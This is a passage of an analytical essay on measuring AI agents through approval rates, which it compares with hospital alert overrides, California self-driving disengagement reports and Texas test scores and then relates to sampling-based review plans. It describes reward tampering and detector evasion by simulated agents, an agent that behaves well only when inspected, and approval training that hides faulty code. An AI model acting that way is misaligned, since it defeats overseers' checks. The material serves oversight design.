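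An individual's override rate was a weak indicator of poor judgement. The 25 heaviest overriders dismissed 95% of kidney alerts, while a comparison group dismissed 79%, but the comparison group's overrides were appropriate only slightly more often.

Expert verdicts also vary between studies in ways that are hard to explain. Rehr and colleagues found that doctors in intensive care overrode about 87% of interaction alerts in 2016, and judged none of the overrides appropriate. In another intensive-care study that began the same year, Wong and colleagues found an override rate of 92% and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Either the alerts or the standards must have differed greatly. Close agreement among a study's experts means they applied their criteria consistently, but experts elsewhere might choose other criteria.

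### Removing alerts because doctors override them

Hospitals have good reason to remove some alerts, because doctors who see too many irrelevant ones may start to ignore the important ones. In *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, researchers at a medical centre in Jeddah reviewed 11,350 high-priority alerts that physicians and pharmacists had overridden in four months of 2020. They wanted to find out which alerts needed changing. Because the review came before any changes, it can't show whether the changes reduced the number of alerts or affected patients.

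The override rate alone would be a dangerous basis for such a decision. If a hospital with the figures in the table above switched off every type of alert that doctors overrode more than 75% of the time, it would remove allergy alerts, which doctors mostly had good reason to override. But it would also remove kidney alerts, where 88% of the overrides were mistakes, and so would treat its doctors' errors as evidence against the alerts.

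Poly and colleagues suggest revising alerts about duplicate drugs, allergies and preferred drugs first, because experts agreed with many of those overrides. Expert agreement is a better criterion than the override rate, but it leaves out the alerts that doctors followed. In Nanji and colleagues' study, doctors followed 71% of the alerts about duplicate drugs. Removing these alerts would spare doctors some interruptions but also remove the warnings that prevent real duplications. To compare the two effects, experts would have to review the accepted alerts as well.

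Prescribers may still override most alerts even after the least important ones are filtered out. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, they overrode 60% of interaction alerts that had already been screened to minimize unimportant warnings. Without a comparison from before the screening, it is impossible to tell how much it helped.

Five of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined adverse drug effects, and the review lists an increase after inappropriate overrides in all five. So some of the alerts that doctors dismiss are worth keeping. This evidence doesn't cover alerts that hospitals have removed, where harm would be much harder to detect because experts would have no overrides to review. This is the selective labels problem again, and only data on patient outcomes could solve it.

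A hospital can also reduce overrides by using hard-stop alerts, which don't let the doctor continue with the order as written. Poly and colleagues say hard stops might prevent inappropriate overrides but advise using them judiciously. A hard stop's override rate is zero however bad the alert is, so the hospital can't use the rate to judge the alert.

### What California counted

California collected a similar number for self-driving cars. Under rules that date from 2014, companies that tested these cars on public roads had to report their disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode in either of two situations:

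- The technology had failed.
- Safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. (For a car without a driver, the equivalent was that somebody's safety required the technology to be switched off.)

The annual report included the miles each car had driven autonomously each month. For each disengagement, the company had to describe the cause, the type of road, and whether the car or a person had initiated it. Companies did not have to report miles per disengagement, but anyone could calculate it from the reports and use it to rank them.

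A ranking of companies by miles per disengagement depends heavily on where the cars drive. Suppose a car has one disengagement per 10,000 miles on freeways and one per 1,000 miles on city streets. Over 100,000 miles, a company that does 90% of its testing on freeways would report 19 disengagements, or one per about 5,300 miles. If it did 90% of its testing in the city, it would report 91, or one per about 1,100 miles. Readers of the reports couldn't correct for this, because companies had to state the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven.

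Companies also had to decide which takeovers to report. A test driver who takes the wheel because a cyclist looks unsteady may never know whether the takeover was necessary for safety. If a company's drivers took over 100 times in 100,000 miles, and 20 of those takeovers were clearly necessary, the company could report 1,000 miles per disengagement by counting all of them or 5,000 by counting only the 20.

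California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 regulations describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's definition covers only technical failures and takeovers needed for safety. Two companies acting in good faith could easily have interpreted the rule differently.

A company could even have improved its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would have been dangerous. Drivers who intervene less make the system look better, as do reviewers who check less.

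### Opportunity is not evidence of gaming

Companies could have used these weaknesses to manipulate their figures, but that doesn't prove any company did. A company might test on freeways because it is developing trucks, or count only clear failures because it reads the rule that way. The DMV's reasons for ending the reports concern what disengagements measure, not dishonest reporting.

In October 2023, a car operated by the California company Cruise dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The case is a reason not to rely entirely on companies' own accounts when a permit is at stake, but it is not evidence about disengagement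 counts.

The pressure to manipulate disengagement counts was probably weaker than at an approval gate, because the reporting rule set no threshold for gaining or losing a permit. But a good public ranking could still help a company attract investors or customers.

In April 2025, the California DMV proposed a step toward using disengagement counts to control driverless testing. Under the plan described in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), a company applying to test without a driver would have had to report its disengagements from the previous year, their causes, and what it had done about them. The DMV would still have judged each application as a whole, without a fixed limit on disengagements.

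### The replacement in 2026

The DMV abandoned this plan and removed the disengagement reports in the rules it finalized in April 2026, saying it no longer considered disengagements "the most meaningful metric of automated driving system safety performance." Companies had collectively opposed expanding the reports, arguing that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons and that other measures are more closely tied to safety. The DMV agreed, adding that the new data would reflect actual performance problems instead of operational decisions or conservative safety practices.

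The companies had an interest in reporting less, but they were right that counting precautionary takeovers makes cautious companies look worse. The DMV could still have kept the old count for its own information and added better measures.

The text that California DMV adopted requires several new kinds of monthly report from companies testing self-driving cars:

- In tests with a driver, companies must report each time the driver takes over in response to a system failure, a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably.
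- In tests without a driver, they must report immobilizations, which are cases where a car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue without a person driving or retrieving it.
- They must report sudden braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, if the car slows by 3 metres per second or more at a rate above a set threshold.
- They must report the miles driven autonomously, separately for tests with and without a driver.

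The braking reports depend least on human judgement, because the car's instruments can measure whether it braked hard enough to cross the threshold. The reports can still be misleading, because a car that brakes hard to avoid hitting a child has done the right thing.

The DMV also requires companies to report system failures whatever their simulations predict would have happened next. Without this clause, a company could leave out a takeover because a simulation suggested the car would have avoided a crash anyway. The DMV evidently considered this possibility, but the clause is not evidence that any company had done it.

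Which takeovers belong in the system-failure reports is still open to interpretation. If a car's software misjudges a cyclist's speed and the driver takes over, the company might argue that the software made a poor decision but didn't malfunction. The old definition would have included this takeover if it was needed for safety. The new one also covers degraded performance, so the DMV could insist on a report, but that depends largely on how it applies the definition.

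A company that wants to extend its driverless testing to new areas, other types of road or much higher speeds must include the previous year's system failures in its application. DMV has chosen a number more closely related to safety than the number of disengagements, but companies may also have a stronger reason to keep it low.

It is too early to tell how well the new measures work. The regulations took effect on April 28, 2026, according to TÜV Rheinland's regulatory notice *USA*. The reporting requirements apply from August 26, 120 days later, so companies have only just begun to submit reports.

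### Where the old reports stopped

Disengagement reports covered only testing. Companies with a deployment permit, which allows them to run a commercial service, did not have to submit them. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly. All companies combined logged about 9 million test miles in the last reporting year. The measurements stopped when the cars gained more autonomy, just as an approval rate can no longer be measured once an agent doesn't have to ask permission.

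Driverless cars often stopped in traffic lanes, but according to the Assembly's paper, the DMV knew of these incidents only from social media and news reports. San Francisco officials thought the known incidents were probably a fraction of the total, because most reported incidents happened late at night, when few people were around to notice. A count of takeovers by test drivers could not have included these incidents, because the cars had no drivers.

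### Longer records, but no training for approval

In the hospital studies, experts who were not responsible for the original decision judged it afterwards using the patient's chart, a check that AI companies' logs mostly lack. The studies confirm that in real work, and not only in a formula, a rejection rate can give almost no information about the quality of a system's proposals. In California, after more than a decade of experience, a regulator decided that the override rate was not a good enough measure of safety.

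However, nobody trained the medication alerts or the driving software directly to win approval. Doctors' overrides don't train an alert to describe the danger more persuasively, and the driving software isn't rewarded for making its test driver feel safe. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on approval made faulty programs harder for people to recognize. The hospital and driving records are therefore more useful for judging approval gates than for judging training on approvals, where the approval rate could become misleading much faster.

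## Separating the reported number from the control signal

A team with an approval gate could get a second, independent judgement, as the hospital studies did, and use one number to control its agent and a different one to report on the agent. Asking who produces the reported number, who can see it and what it may change helps show whether the two numbers are separate.

A team can separate the numbers in three ways:

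- With separate data, the two numbers come from different judgements, so a mistake in one need not appear in the other.
- With separate ownership, somebody who has no stake in the result chooses the cases and calculates the reported number.
- With separate authority, the reported number can't change the system by itself, and a person has to decide what to do about it.

Any of these can fail if people or automated graders see information they shouldn't. Suppose an expert rechecks 50 of an engineer's 1,000 approvals each month. An engineer who knows in advance which 50 will be rechecked can review those carefully and approve the rest without reading them, and the expert will report that the engineer reviews very well. For a related reason, as of September 2026, OpenAI hides its models' reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) from automated graders during training,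 so the graders can't reward reasoning that merely looks good.

### Two dashboards fed by the same clicks

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals a month, and 100 of them are bad. Reviewers never reject a good proposal. They catch 60 of the bad ones in January but only 20 in June, so the gate's approval rate rises from 94% to 98%. Another department runs a second dashboard with its own staff and software, and its figures have no effect on the agent. This dashboard shows the same rise because it uses the same log.

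The second dashboard has a separate owner and doesn't control the system, but it can't show that the reviewers have got worse because it contains the same mistakes. The two figures would agree however bad the reviewing became. By contrast, an expert who carefully judged 200 random proposals each month would find about 20 bad ones both times.

The team could instead split the log at random, using half of the decisions for the gate and half for the report. When the team picks the version with the highest approval rate out of many, luck inflates that rate, and measuring it again on the other half removes the inflation. The split doesn't correct for inattention, because both halves contain decisions by the same tired reviewers. The report needs judgements made differently, with more time or with knowledge of what happened afterwards.

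Using a second program to grade drafts doesn't guarantee separate data either. If it grades them against earlier approvals, as one of Weber and Taneja's scorers does, it will repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

### Scores that may not decide

Two recent proposals focus on separating measurement from authority. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) describes Praxa, software that stands between a language model and the tools it uses. A new version of an agent starts as a candidate and must be qualified, then reviewed, before it becomes active. A good benchmark result can help it qualify, but activation also requires an independent review and a signed decision. A summary score may describe the evidence, but it "has no serving authority", meaning it can't put a version into service.

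Creadore's reason is that a weighted score could let better speed or accuracy make up for an authorization failure. Suppose a score adds one point for each percentage point of accuracy and subtracts five for each unauthorized action. A version that gains six percentage points of accuracy but takes one unauthorized action would outscore a predecessor that took none. Praxa rejects such a version whatever its total score.

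In one comparison, a candidate and the existing version each completed all 180 trials, and the candidate used 37% fewer tokens. It passed the benchmark gate, but Praxa's record still listed its serving authority as "none", as the software's design requires. Creadore also reports that the software passed all 1,116 automated tests, although he ran them himself and hasn't published the full transcripts.

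These tests check that the program follows its own rules, but they can't show that a score stays more accurate when it has no authority over the system's actions. Creadore has designed a larger study that would remove safeguards one at a time, including the signed decision, but he hasn't run it. It would count unauthorized actions, false claims of success and completed tasks, so it wouldn't measure whether the score stays informative either.

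A small pilot of an earlier reliability layer illustrates how hard it is to get separate data. An agent tried 12 programming tasks three times each and succeeded in 17 of the 36 attempts. With added planning, self-checking and error recovery, it again succeeded 17 times but used 37% more input tokens. The same model did the work and checked it, so Creadore suggests that the check could miss its errors. The pilot is too small to tell whether self-checking helps in general.

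*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record of an AI system's reasoning, containing a claim, the evidence for it, any objections and a verdict. A summary score adds points for practices such as considering alternative explanations, and subtracts points for unsupported premises, overclaiming and resource use. Chang and Chang call this score "a reporting device, not a training target". A system trained on this score could list junk alternatives to offset the penalty for overclaiming, or stop reasoning early to reduce resource use.

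But they then allow developers to optimize the score once a system meets hard limits, such as a maximum share of unsupported premises. Suppose that limit is 10%, and the score is the share of relevant alternatives considered minus the share of unsupported premises. A system that lists as many alternatives as it can might cover 90% of the relevant ones with 8% of its premises unsupported, and score 0.82. A more careful system that covers 60% and supports every premise would score 0.60. The limit prevents the worst outcomes, but the score is still a training target for systems that meet it.

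TRACE also separates a verdict about evidence from permission to act. In a hypothetical flood rescue, a model gives a boat route a 92% chance of success, but the conditions differ from those in which its predictions are reliable. The record's verdict is to defer, and the program that approves plans holds the boat until a drone can inspect the channel. A more cautious program could hold the boat even if the record supported sending it.

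However, the boat can't leave if a record fails a hard limit. In Chang and Chang's design, a record can't authorize an action but can still block one, so developers would still have a reason to produce records that pass. Chang and Chang leave testing the system in operation to future work. Like Praxa, TRACE is therefore a design for separate authority, with no evidence yet about how much the separation improves the score.

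### Asking about a different action

Another approach still trains on approvals but stops an action from influencing its own rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that can tamper with their feedback, for example by changing a stored rating. Ordinary training makes tampering more common if it raises the rating.

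Decoupled approval changes how the agent collects ratings:

1. The agent observes its current situation.
2. It picks two actions independently, using its current probabilities for each action. It will carry out one and ask about the other.
3. It carries out the first action, and the supervisor rates the second.
4. The training program reads the recorded rating, which the agent's action may have distorted. It uses this rating to adjust the probability of the action that the agent asked about.

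Suppose an agent can either repair a fault, which the supervisor rates at 1, or tamper with the rating system, which the supervisor rates at 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next rating the system records.

| Action carried out | Recorded rating if asked about repairing | Recorded rating if asked about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |

In ordinary approval training, the agent always asks about the action it has just taken. Repairing therefore scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so training favours tampering. With decoupled approval, if the agent tampers with probability p, the average score is 1 + 10p for questions about repairing and 10p for questions about tampering. Repairing scores 1 higher, which is the true difference, however often the agent tampers.

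Uesato and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let v(k) be the supervisor's real rating of the action k that the agent asks about, and c the distortion from the action it carries out. The recorded rating is v(k) + c. One of their methods changes the agent's settings θ, on average, in proportion to:

E[(v(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[v(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]

Here π(k) is the probability that the agent picks k, and ∇ log π(k) is the change in settings that would make k more likely. The last term splits into two averages because the agent picks its two actions independently. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇ log π(k) is zero and the distortion disappears.

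Uesato and colleagues compare decoupled approval with having a person rate each action before the agent carries it out, which they consider impractical. Approval prompts already work that way, so an agent that must wait for approval can't use an action to distort the approval of that action. Decoupled approval would mainly help when an agent has to act before its supervisor can respond.

### What the simulated agents did

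The test took place in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. A neural network trained on the true rewards acted as the supervisor instead of a person, and it did not specifically penalize tampering. The table shows results from the main task, averaged over two training runs per agent.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
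|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Feedback that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering under both policy gradient and Q-learning, two common ways to train an agent. Under policy gradient, it lowered the rate to that of an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. But most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from ordinary approval training. The approval agents were trained to maximize only their next rating, so they tampered when they happened to pass a block but had no incentive to look for one.

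The experiment that penalized tampering is the best evidence here for keeping a reported number out of training. The researchers trained a detector that caught every episode of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. They then used the detector to penalize another agent during training and to end any episode it flagged as probable tampering. This agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector's cutoff in 46% of episodes.

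A detector that worked well for reporting failed as a training signal in the same simulated world. Uesato and colleagues point out that developers could instead use a detector only to decide whether to deploy an agent, since it would then not influence training. The result comes from one task, and the agent in the first test had no reason to hide its tampering. Still, the experiment shows directly that training against a measure can make it unreliable.

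### Errors that decoupling leaves in place

The proof assumes that an action distorts every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise only its own rating. For example, an agent might leave a message that persuades its supervisor to approve of tampering without changing the supervisor's opinion of repairs.

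In the example above, questions about repairing would then always earn 1, while questions about tampering would earn 10p on average. Training would favour tampering if the agent tampered more than 10% of the time and repairing if it tampered less, so decoupling would still help an agent that rarely tampers. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something like this holds more generally, but they haven't proved it.

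Decoupled approval also can't correct a supervisor's mistakes. Suppose an engineer rates a quick fix at 1 and a slower fix at 0.8, without noticing that the quick one damages customer records. The method would train the agent to prefer the quick fix. It depends on accurate ratings, which Wen and colleagues' evaluators often couldn't have given.

Rating an action that the agent didn't take may be harder, because the supervisor has to imagine what would have happened. An engineer who rates a rollback after seeing it work has more information than one who rates a hypothetical rollback. The simulated agents also needed about 100 million steps of experience, far too many for a person to rate, although other approval methods have learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

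Approvals of hypothetical actions still control training, so if a team reported the approval rate among them, the agent would again be learning to raise the reported number.

### Texas's two sets of test scores

The best real-world comparison between a score that people are under pressure to raise and a separate score comes from American schools. In the 1990s, students in Texas had to pass a state test to graduate. The scores also affected the evaluations of teachers and principals, and sometimes their pay. Students in some of the same grades also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which had no such consequences.

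The two tests differed in all three forms of separation. The national assessment used different questions from the state test. Outsiders selected the schools, and trained consultants gave the tests, although some could be local school district staff. Each student answered only a sample of the questions, and no school received its own score. Teachers gave the state test to their own students.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared gains on the two tests in standard deviations, a unit that can be used across tests with different scales. As a reference point, third graders in small classes in Tennessee scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher in reading than those in large classes.

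Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of white fourth graders in Texas rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test but only 0.13 on the national assessment. Students of color gained up to 0.49 on the state test, compared with 0.15 on the national one. National assessment scores rose about as much in the rest of the country, so even the smaller gains weren't clearly due to Texas's policies.

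Texas's fourth-grade mathematics scores on the national assessment rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, considerably more than in the country as a whole. Scores on the state test rose even more, though over a slightly different period, 1994 to 1998.

The tests also showed different trends in racial inequality. Officials credited Texas with narrowing the gap between white and minority students. The gap did shrink on the state test, but it grew slightly on the national assessment. By 1998, the gap between Black and white students was about half as large on the state test as on the national one.

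### Other explanations for the Texas gains

Klein and colleagues don't claim to know why the results differed. They consider narrow test preparation a plausible explanation, because Texas published the questions after each test and the next year's version looked much the same. Students could practise those types of question without getting better at reading or mathematics in general. Teachers in Texas reported spending much of their class time on test preparation. There are also a few documented cases of cheating, but nobody knows how common cheating was.

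Differences in content between the two tests could explain some of the gap without any distortion. If Texas taught its own curriculum well, its students might learn skills that the national assessment didn't cover. Klein and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't compare the tests' content in detail, but they ask how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country.

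Students may also try less hard on a test with no consequences. If their effort on the national assessment stayed about the same each year, low effort would reduce every year's scores without affecting the gains from year to year. But if rising pressure made students try harder on the state test each year, its scores could rise without more learning.

Other adjustments would make the contrast larger. Some students answered nearly every question on the state test correctly, so their scores had little room to rise, which would make the state test's gains look too small. It would also make the racial gap look too narrow, because more white students had high scores. Texas excluded more students with disabilities over time and held more students back a grade, and both changes could have inflated even the modest gains on the national assessment.

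Klein and colleagues also gave three tests of their own to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. The table shows the correlations between scores on different tests, first for individual students and then for school averages.

| Pair of tests | Students | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' mathematics and hands-on science tests | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| State mathematics and researchers' mathematics tests | 0.46 | 0.02 |
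| State mathematics and state reading tests | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Students who did well in mathematics on the state test usually did well on the researchers' mathematics test too, but a school's average on one test was almost useless for predicting its average on the other. An official who used the state test to rank schools by how well they taught mathematics could have produced a ranking unrelated to results on the researchers' test. A similar problem could arise if a team found that approvals tracked quality for individual proposals, then used approval rates to rank agents that had different reviewers.

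With only 20 schools, however, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.45. The schools were all in one part of Texas, and Klein and colleagues are reluctant to draw conclusions about other schools.

Texas had also tried an outside check. In 1999, the state education agency gave a commercial national test to a sample of students, who scored slightly above the national norm in most subjects. But each participating school chose which classrooms and students would take it. Although the data came from a separate test, the schools still controlled the sample and could have picked their best students. The agency didn't publish those students' state test scores, which could have shown whether they were typical.

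Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes a dispute between Klein and colleagues and another RAND team, whose earlier study had praised Texas's gains on the national assessment. That study compared states after accounting for differences in their students. The dispute is mostly about how well Texas did compared with other states, and it doesn't explain the gap between the two tests.

Klein and colleagues cite evidence of inflated scores and unwanted test preparation outside Texas, including a 1998 study of Kentucky by Koretz and Barron. This makes it less likely that Texas was unusual. But comparing the Texas test with the national assessment can't show which form of separation mattered most, because the two tests differed in their questions, administration and consequences.

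### Does separation waste information?

Careful judgements take time to collect, so a team that reserves some for reporting has fewer for improving its agent. If it has 1,000 and reserves 200, the estimates it makes from the rest have standard errors about 12% larger, which is a small loss of precision. If it has only 20 judgements about deleting databases and reserves 10, neither half will be much use. Reserving judgements is therefore most damaging for rare, dangerous actions, where mistakes matter most.

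The national assessment didn't take place every year, covered only some grades and subjects, and produced no scores for individual schools. These limits made it harder to distort, but they also meant a principal couldn't use it to find out whether a new way of teaching fractions had worked.

Using a report for control can also help. In the apple-collecting experiments, the researchers added the penalty for tampering to an agent whose feedback was already secure. Its tampering fell from 6% of episodes to 2%, and its average reward dropped slightly, from 14.8 to 14.4. This agent had no reason to evade the detector, so the detector could correct a few mistakes without much risk. The same penalty failed when tampering was highly rewarded. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining penalties with a training method that doesn't reward undetected tampering.

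A team could also train on its reserved judgements once the report is out, and collect new ones for the next report. Texas's published questions show the risk in this. If each new set of cases closely resembles the last, the agent can learn to handle those cases without improving elsewhere.

### When a report still influences decisions

Most reports eventually influence a decision, since one that never did would be hard to justify. Under Praxa's rules, a score can't activate a new version, but the person reviewing the version can see its score. If reviewers always activate the highest-scoring of 20 versions, they select for the score as strongly as an automatic rule would. People at OpenAI also made the decision to release the flattering GPT-4o update, and they gave favourable user data more weight than testers' doubts.

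Whether a score controls decisions in practice is partly an empirical question. If reviewers have activated all 30 versions that scored above 90 and none of the 30 that scored below, they may be deferring to the score or reaching the same conclusions independently. The team could find out by asking reviewers to judge some versions before seeing the score. If reviewers often disagree with the score before seeing it but rarely afterward, it influences their decisions more than the formal rules provide for.

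A measure can be influential and still be reliable. The national assessment mattered a great deal to politicians in Texas, and Klein and colleagues published their results two weeks before a presidential election in which the state's governor was a candidate. But teachers had little opportunity or reason to prepare students for the assessment, because their school might not be in the sample, each student would answer only some of the questions, and results would not be reported for individual schools.

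Klein and colleagues suggest one set of measures for decisions about students and another for decisions about teachers and schools. The second set would use sampling and outside administration, which would make it harder to prepare for, but schools would have a strong reason to try because their evaluations would depend on it. Klein and colleagues therefore also recommend occasional audit tests to check whether gains on the main test are real.

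Managers can use an independent report to stop a release without making the report inaccurate. If an expert carefully judges 200 proposals and finds that 30 are bad, that finding remains true after the managers act on it. Later reports may become inaccurate if developers keep adjusting the agent and repeating the same test until it passes.

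## Rules that use approvals and keep them informative

A team can let approvals decide how much an agent does alone and still learn from them, as long as people keep checking a random share of its work. Factories have had rules of this kind since 1943, when the statistician Harold Dodge published a plan for inspecting goods as they come off a production line. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes how it works:

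1. Inspect every item until i items in a row have passed.
2. After that, inspect only a randomly chosen fraction f of the items.
3. As soon as an inspected item fails, go back to inspecting everything.

For an AI agent, the items are proposals and an approval counts as a pass. The plan is then an approval gate, but review never stops, so it keeps producing new judgements. Because people check a random selection of proposals, the checked ones should resemble the unchecked ones.

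The average fraction of items that people inspect, F, depends on the bad-action share q:

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^i)

The term (1 − q)^i is the chance that i items in a row are all good. It equals 1 when no items are bad, so people inspect only the fraction f, and it is close to zero when many are bad, so people inspect nearly everything.

### The plan with poor inspectors

Suppose i is 50, f is 10% and 10% of the items are bad. Perfect inspectors rarely see 50 good items in a row, so they inspect 95.6% of the output. Inspectors who catch only 13.6% of bad items, as Anthropic's testers did with planted commands, reject only 1.36% of what they inspect, so qd replaces q in the formula for F.

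| | Perfect inspectors | Inspectors who catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspections before 50 passes in a row | 1,930 | 72 |
| Average number of items before sampling finds a failure | 100 | 735 |
| Share of items inspected | 95.6% | 18.1% |
| Bad items remaining in the output | 0.44% | 9.75% |

With perfect inspectors, bad items get through only among the 4.4% that nobody inspects. Poor inspectors miss most of the bad items they see, and under the plan they also inspect fewer items. Having them inspect everything would help only a little, since 8.6% of the output would still be bad.

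Perfect inspection also guarantees that at most about 2.2% of the output is bad on average, however bad the incoming items are, as long as q stays constant. The worst case occurs when about 4% of the incoming items are bad, because a much worse process fails often enough to keep everything under inspection. Inspectors who catch 13.6% of bad items provide no useful guarantee, since about 86% of the output would be bad if every incoming item were bad.

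These calculations assume that items are independent, that inspectors replace or correct every bad item they catch, and that they never reject a good one. False rejections increase the amount of review. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of a flawless agent's proposals, they will review 23% of its work instead of 10%.

The formulas also describe long-run averages. In Mayureesawan's simulations, where 0.5% to 5% of items were bad, they were very good approximations for production runs of at least 2,000 items. An agent that makes 300 proposals a month could need nearly seven months to reach that number.

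### When quality changes

Dodge assumed that the share of bad items stays constant. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that perfect inspection still guarantees a limit without this assumption, though the limit is different. According to Hryniewicz, it is (1 − f)/(1 + if), which is 15% in this example.

The worst case is a process run by what one statistician called an "evil demon", who knows which stage of the plan the inspectors are in. The demon makes 50 good items during full inspection and then only bad ones. Inspectors catch a bad item after ten on average, so nine escape in every 60 items. Critics consider this unrealistic for a factory, but it is more plausible for an agent that can tell from its settings whether it has to ask permission, or for an attacker who can find out. A team can make this harder by having the agent submit every proposal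 the same way and only then choosing which to review.

A sudden drop in quality is more likely. Suppose an update causes 20% of an agent's proposals to be bad while people are reviewing a random 10%. The chance that reviewers catch no bad proposals among the first N is (1 − fqd)^N, where f is the fraction of proposals reviewed, q is the fraction that are bad, and d is the fraction of bad proposals that reviewers catch when they see them. Perfect reviewers have a 95% chance of catching at least one bad proposal within about 150 proposals, by which time the agent has made about 30 bad ones. Reviewers who catch only 13.6% of the bad proposals they see need about 1,100 proposals, which include about 220 bad ones.

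Under the American military standard *MIL-STD-1916*, full inspection resumes even without a failure when production has stopped for more than three operating days, or when the units no longer share one configuration and stable production conditions. A team could likewise go back to reviewing everything whenever it changes the agent's model, tools or instructions.

Dodge's original plan can also react too strongly, because a single failure brings back full inspection. A later version brings it back only if a second failure occurs within a set number of further items. Another version adds an immediate check of the next four items. These versions would probably suit human approvals better, since a single rejection may be a reviewer's mistake.

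### A promotion ladder at the border

*Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*, by Decrouez and Robinson, describes a rule with several levels that Australia has used for imported food. For riskier foods, inspectors check every consignment until five in a row pass. They then check 25% until another 20 have passed, and 5% after that. Any failure sends the supply route back to full inspection. The paper's data included about 558,000 records from 2008 to 2014, covering these foods and others under a simpler rule.

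This resembles the promotion rules for AI agents, but the highest level still includes a 5% check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) proposes a similar permanent minimum of approval. Under its design, an agent gains authority one step at a time within each class of action, and a good record in one class doesn't count towards another.

Even with perfect inspection, the plan distorts the failure rate that people calculate from its records, because the results determine when each stage ends. Full inspection has to end with a run of passes, while sampling has to end with a failure. Decrouez and Robinson simulated Dodge's plan with i at 50 and calculated the failure rate at both points:

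| True failure rate | Average estimate when full inspection ends | Average estimate when sampling finds a failure | The second estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.27% | 0.13% |
| 1% | 0.71% | 1.22% | 1.05% |
| 5% | 4.15% | 4.38% | 4.83% |

The approval rate a team sees when it promotes its agent will therefore tend to be too high. Among the lower-risk foods in the Australian data, the correction raised the share of supply routes with an estimated failure rate of 2% or less from 11.7% to 37.1%.

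A simpler solution is to mark a random tenth of all proposals in advance, review those in both stages, and calculate the reported rate only from them over a fixed period. The results then can't affect which proposals are counted in the rate.

### Measuring detection with seeded checks

Dodge's plan depends on reviewers reliably catching bad proposals, but its records don't show whether they do. Seeded checks, the planted bad proposals that Weber and Taneja recommend, can measure how often reviewers catch them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes such tests for AI agents in banking, with software that blocks the planted action before it takes effect. The block has to work even when the reviewer clicks "approve", as many will.

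If the team plants m seeds, the standard error of the detection rate d is the square root of d(1 − d)/m. When d is near 14%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 50 seeds and about 2 points with 1,000. These margins matter because the team uses d to convert a rejection rate into a bad-action share. The last column below assumes that reviewers reject 3% of real proposals and never reject a good one.

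| Seeds caught | 95% confidence interval for d | Bad-action share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 50 | 6% to 27% | 11% to 52% |
| 140 of 1,000 | 12% to 16% | 18% to 25% |
| 47 of 50 | 83% to 99% | 3.0% to 3.6% |

Fifty seeds are therefore enough to confirm that reviewers are good, but not to estimate the share of bad actions when reviewers are poor. In that case the team may not need an exact figure, because a detection rate of either 6% or 27% is a good reason not to rely on the approvals.

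A team could add a condition to Weber and Taneja's promotion formula that the lower end of the confidence interval for d, the share of seeds that reviewers catch, be at least 85%. With 50 seeds, reviewers would have to catch at least 48.

The estimate applies only to bad proposals that resemble the seeds. Suppose half of the seeds are easy to recognize, perhaps because they name a server that doesn't exist. Reviewers catch 90% of those but only 14% of the realistic ones, so the measured detection rate is 52%. With a 3% rejection rate, the team would conclude that about 6% of proposals are bad. If the real bad proposals are as hard to catch as the realistic seeds, the true share is about 21%. The agent's past mistakes make better seeds than invented ones, as long as the team changes names and dates so that reviewers don't remember them.

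### The cost of planting mistakes

Reviewing 1,000 seeds would take about 11 hours at 39 seconds each, the median time for the fullest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Spreading them out among other requests takes much longer. A reviewer who handles 100 requests a day, one of them a seed, needs 50 working days to see 50 seeds and about four years to see 1,000. Twenty reviewers could get through 1,000 in 50 working days, but this would give a precise figure only for the group.

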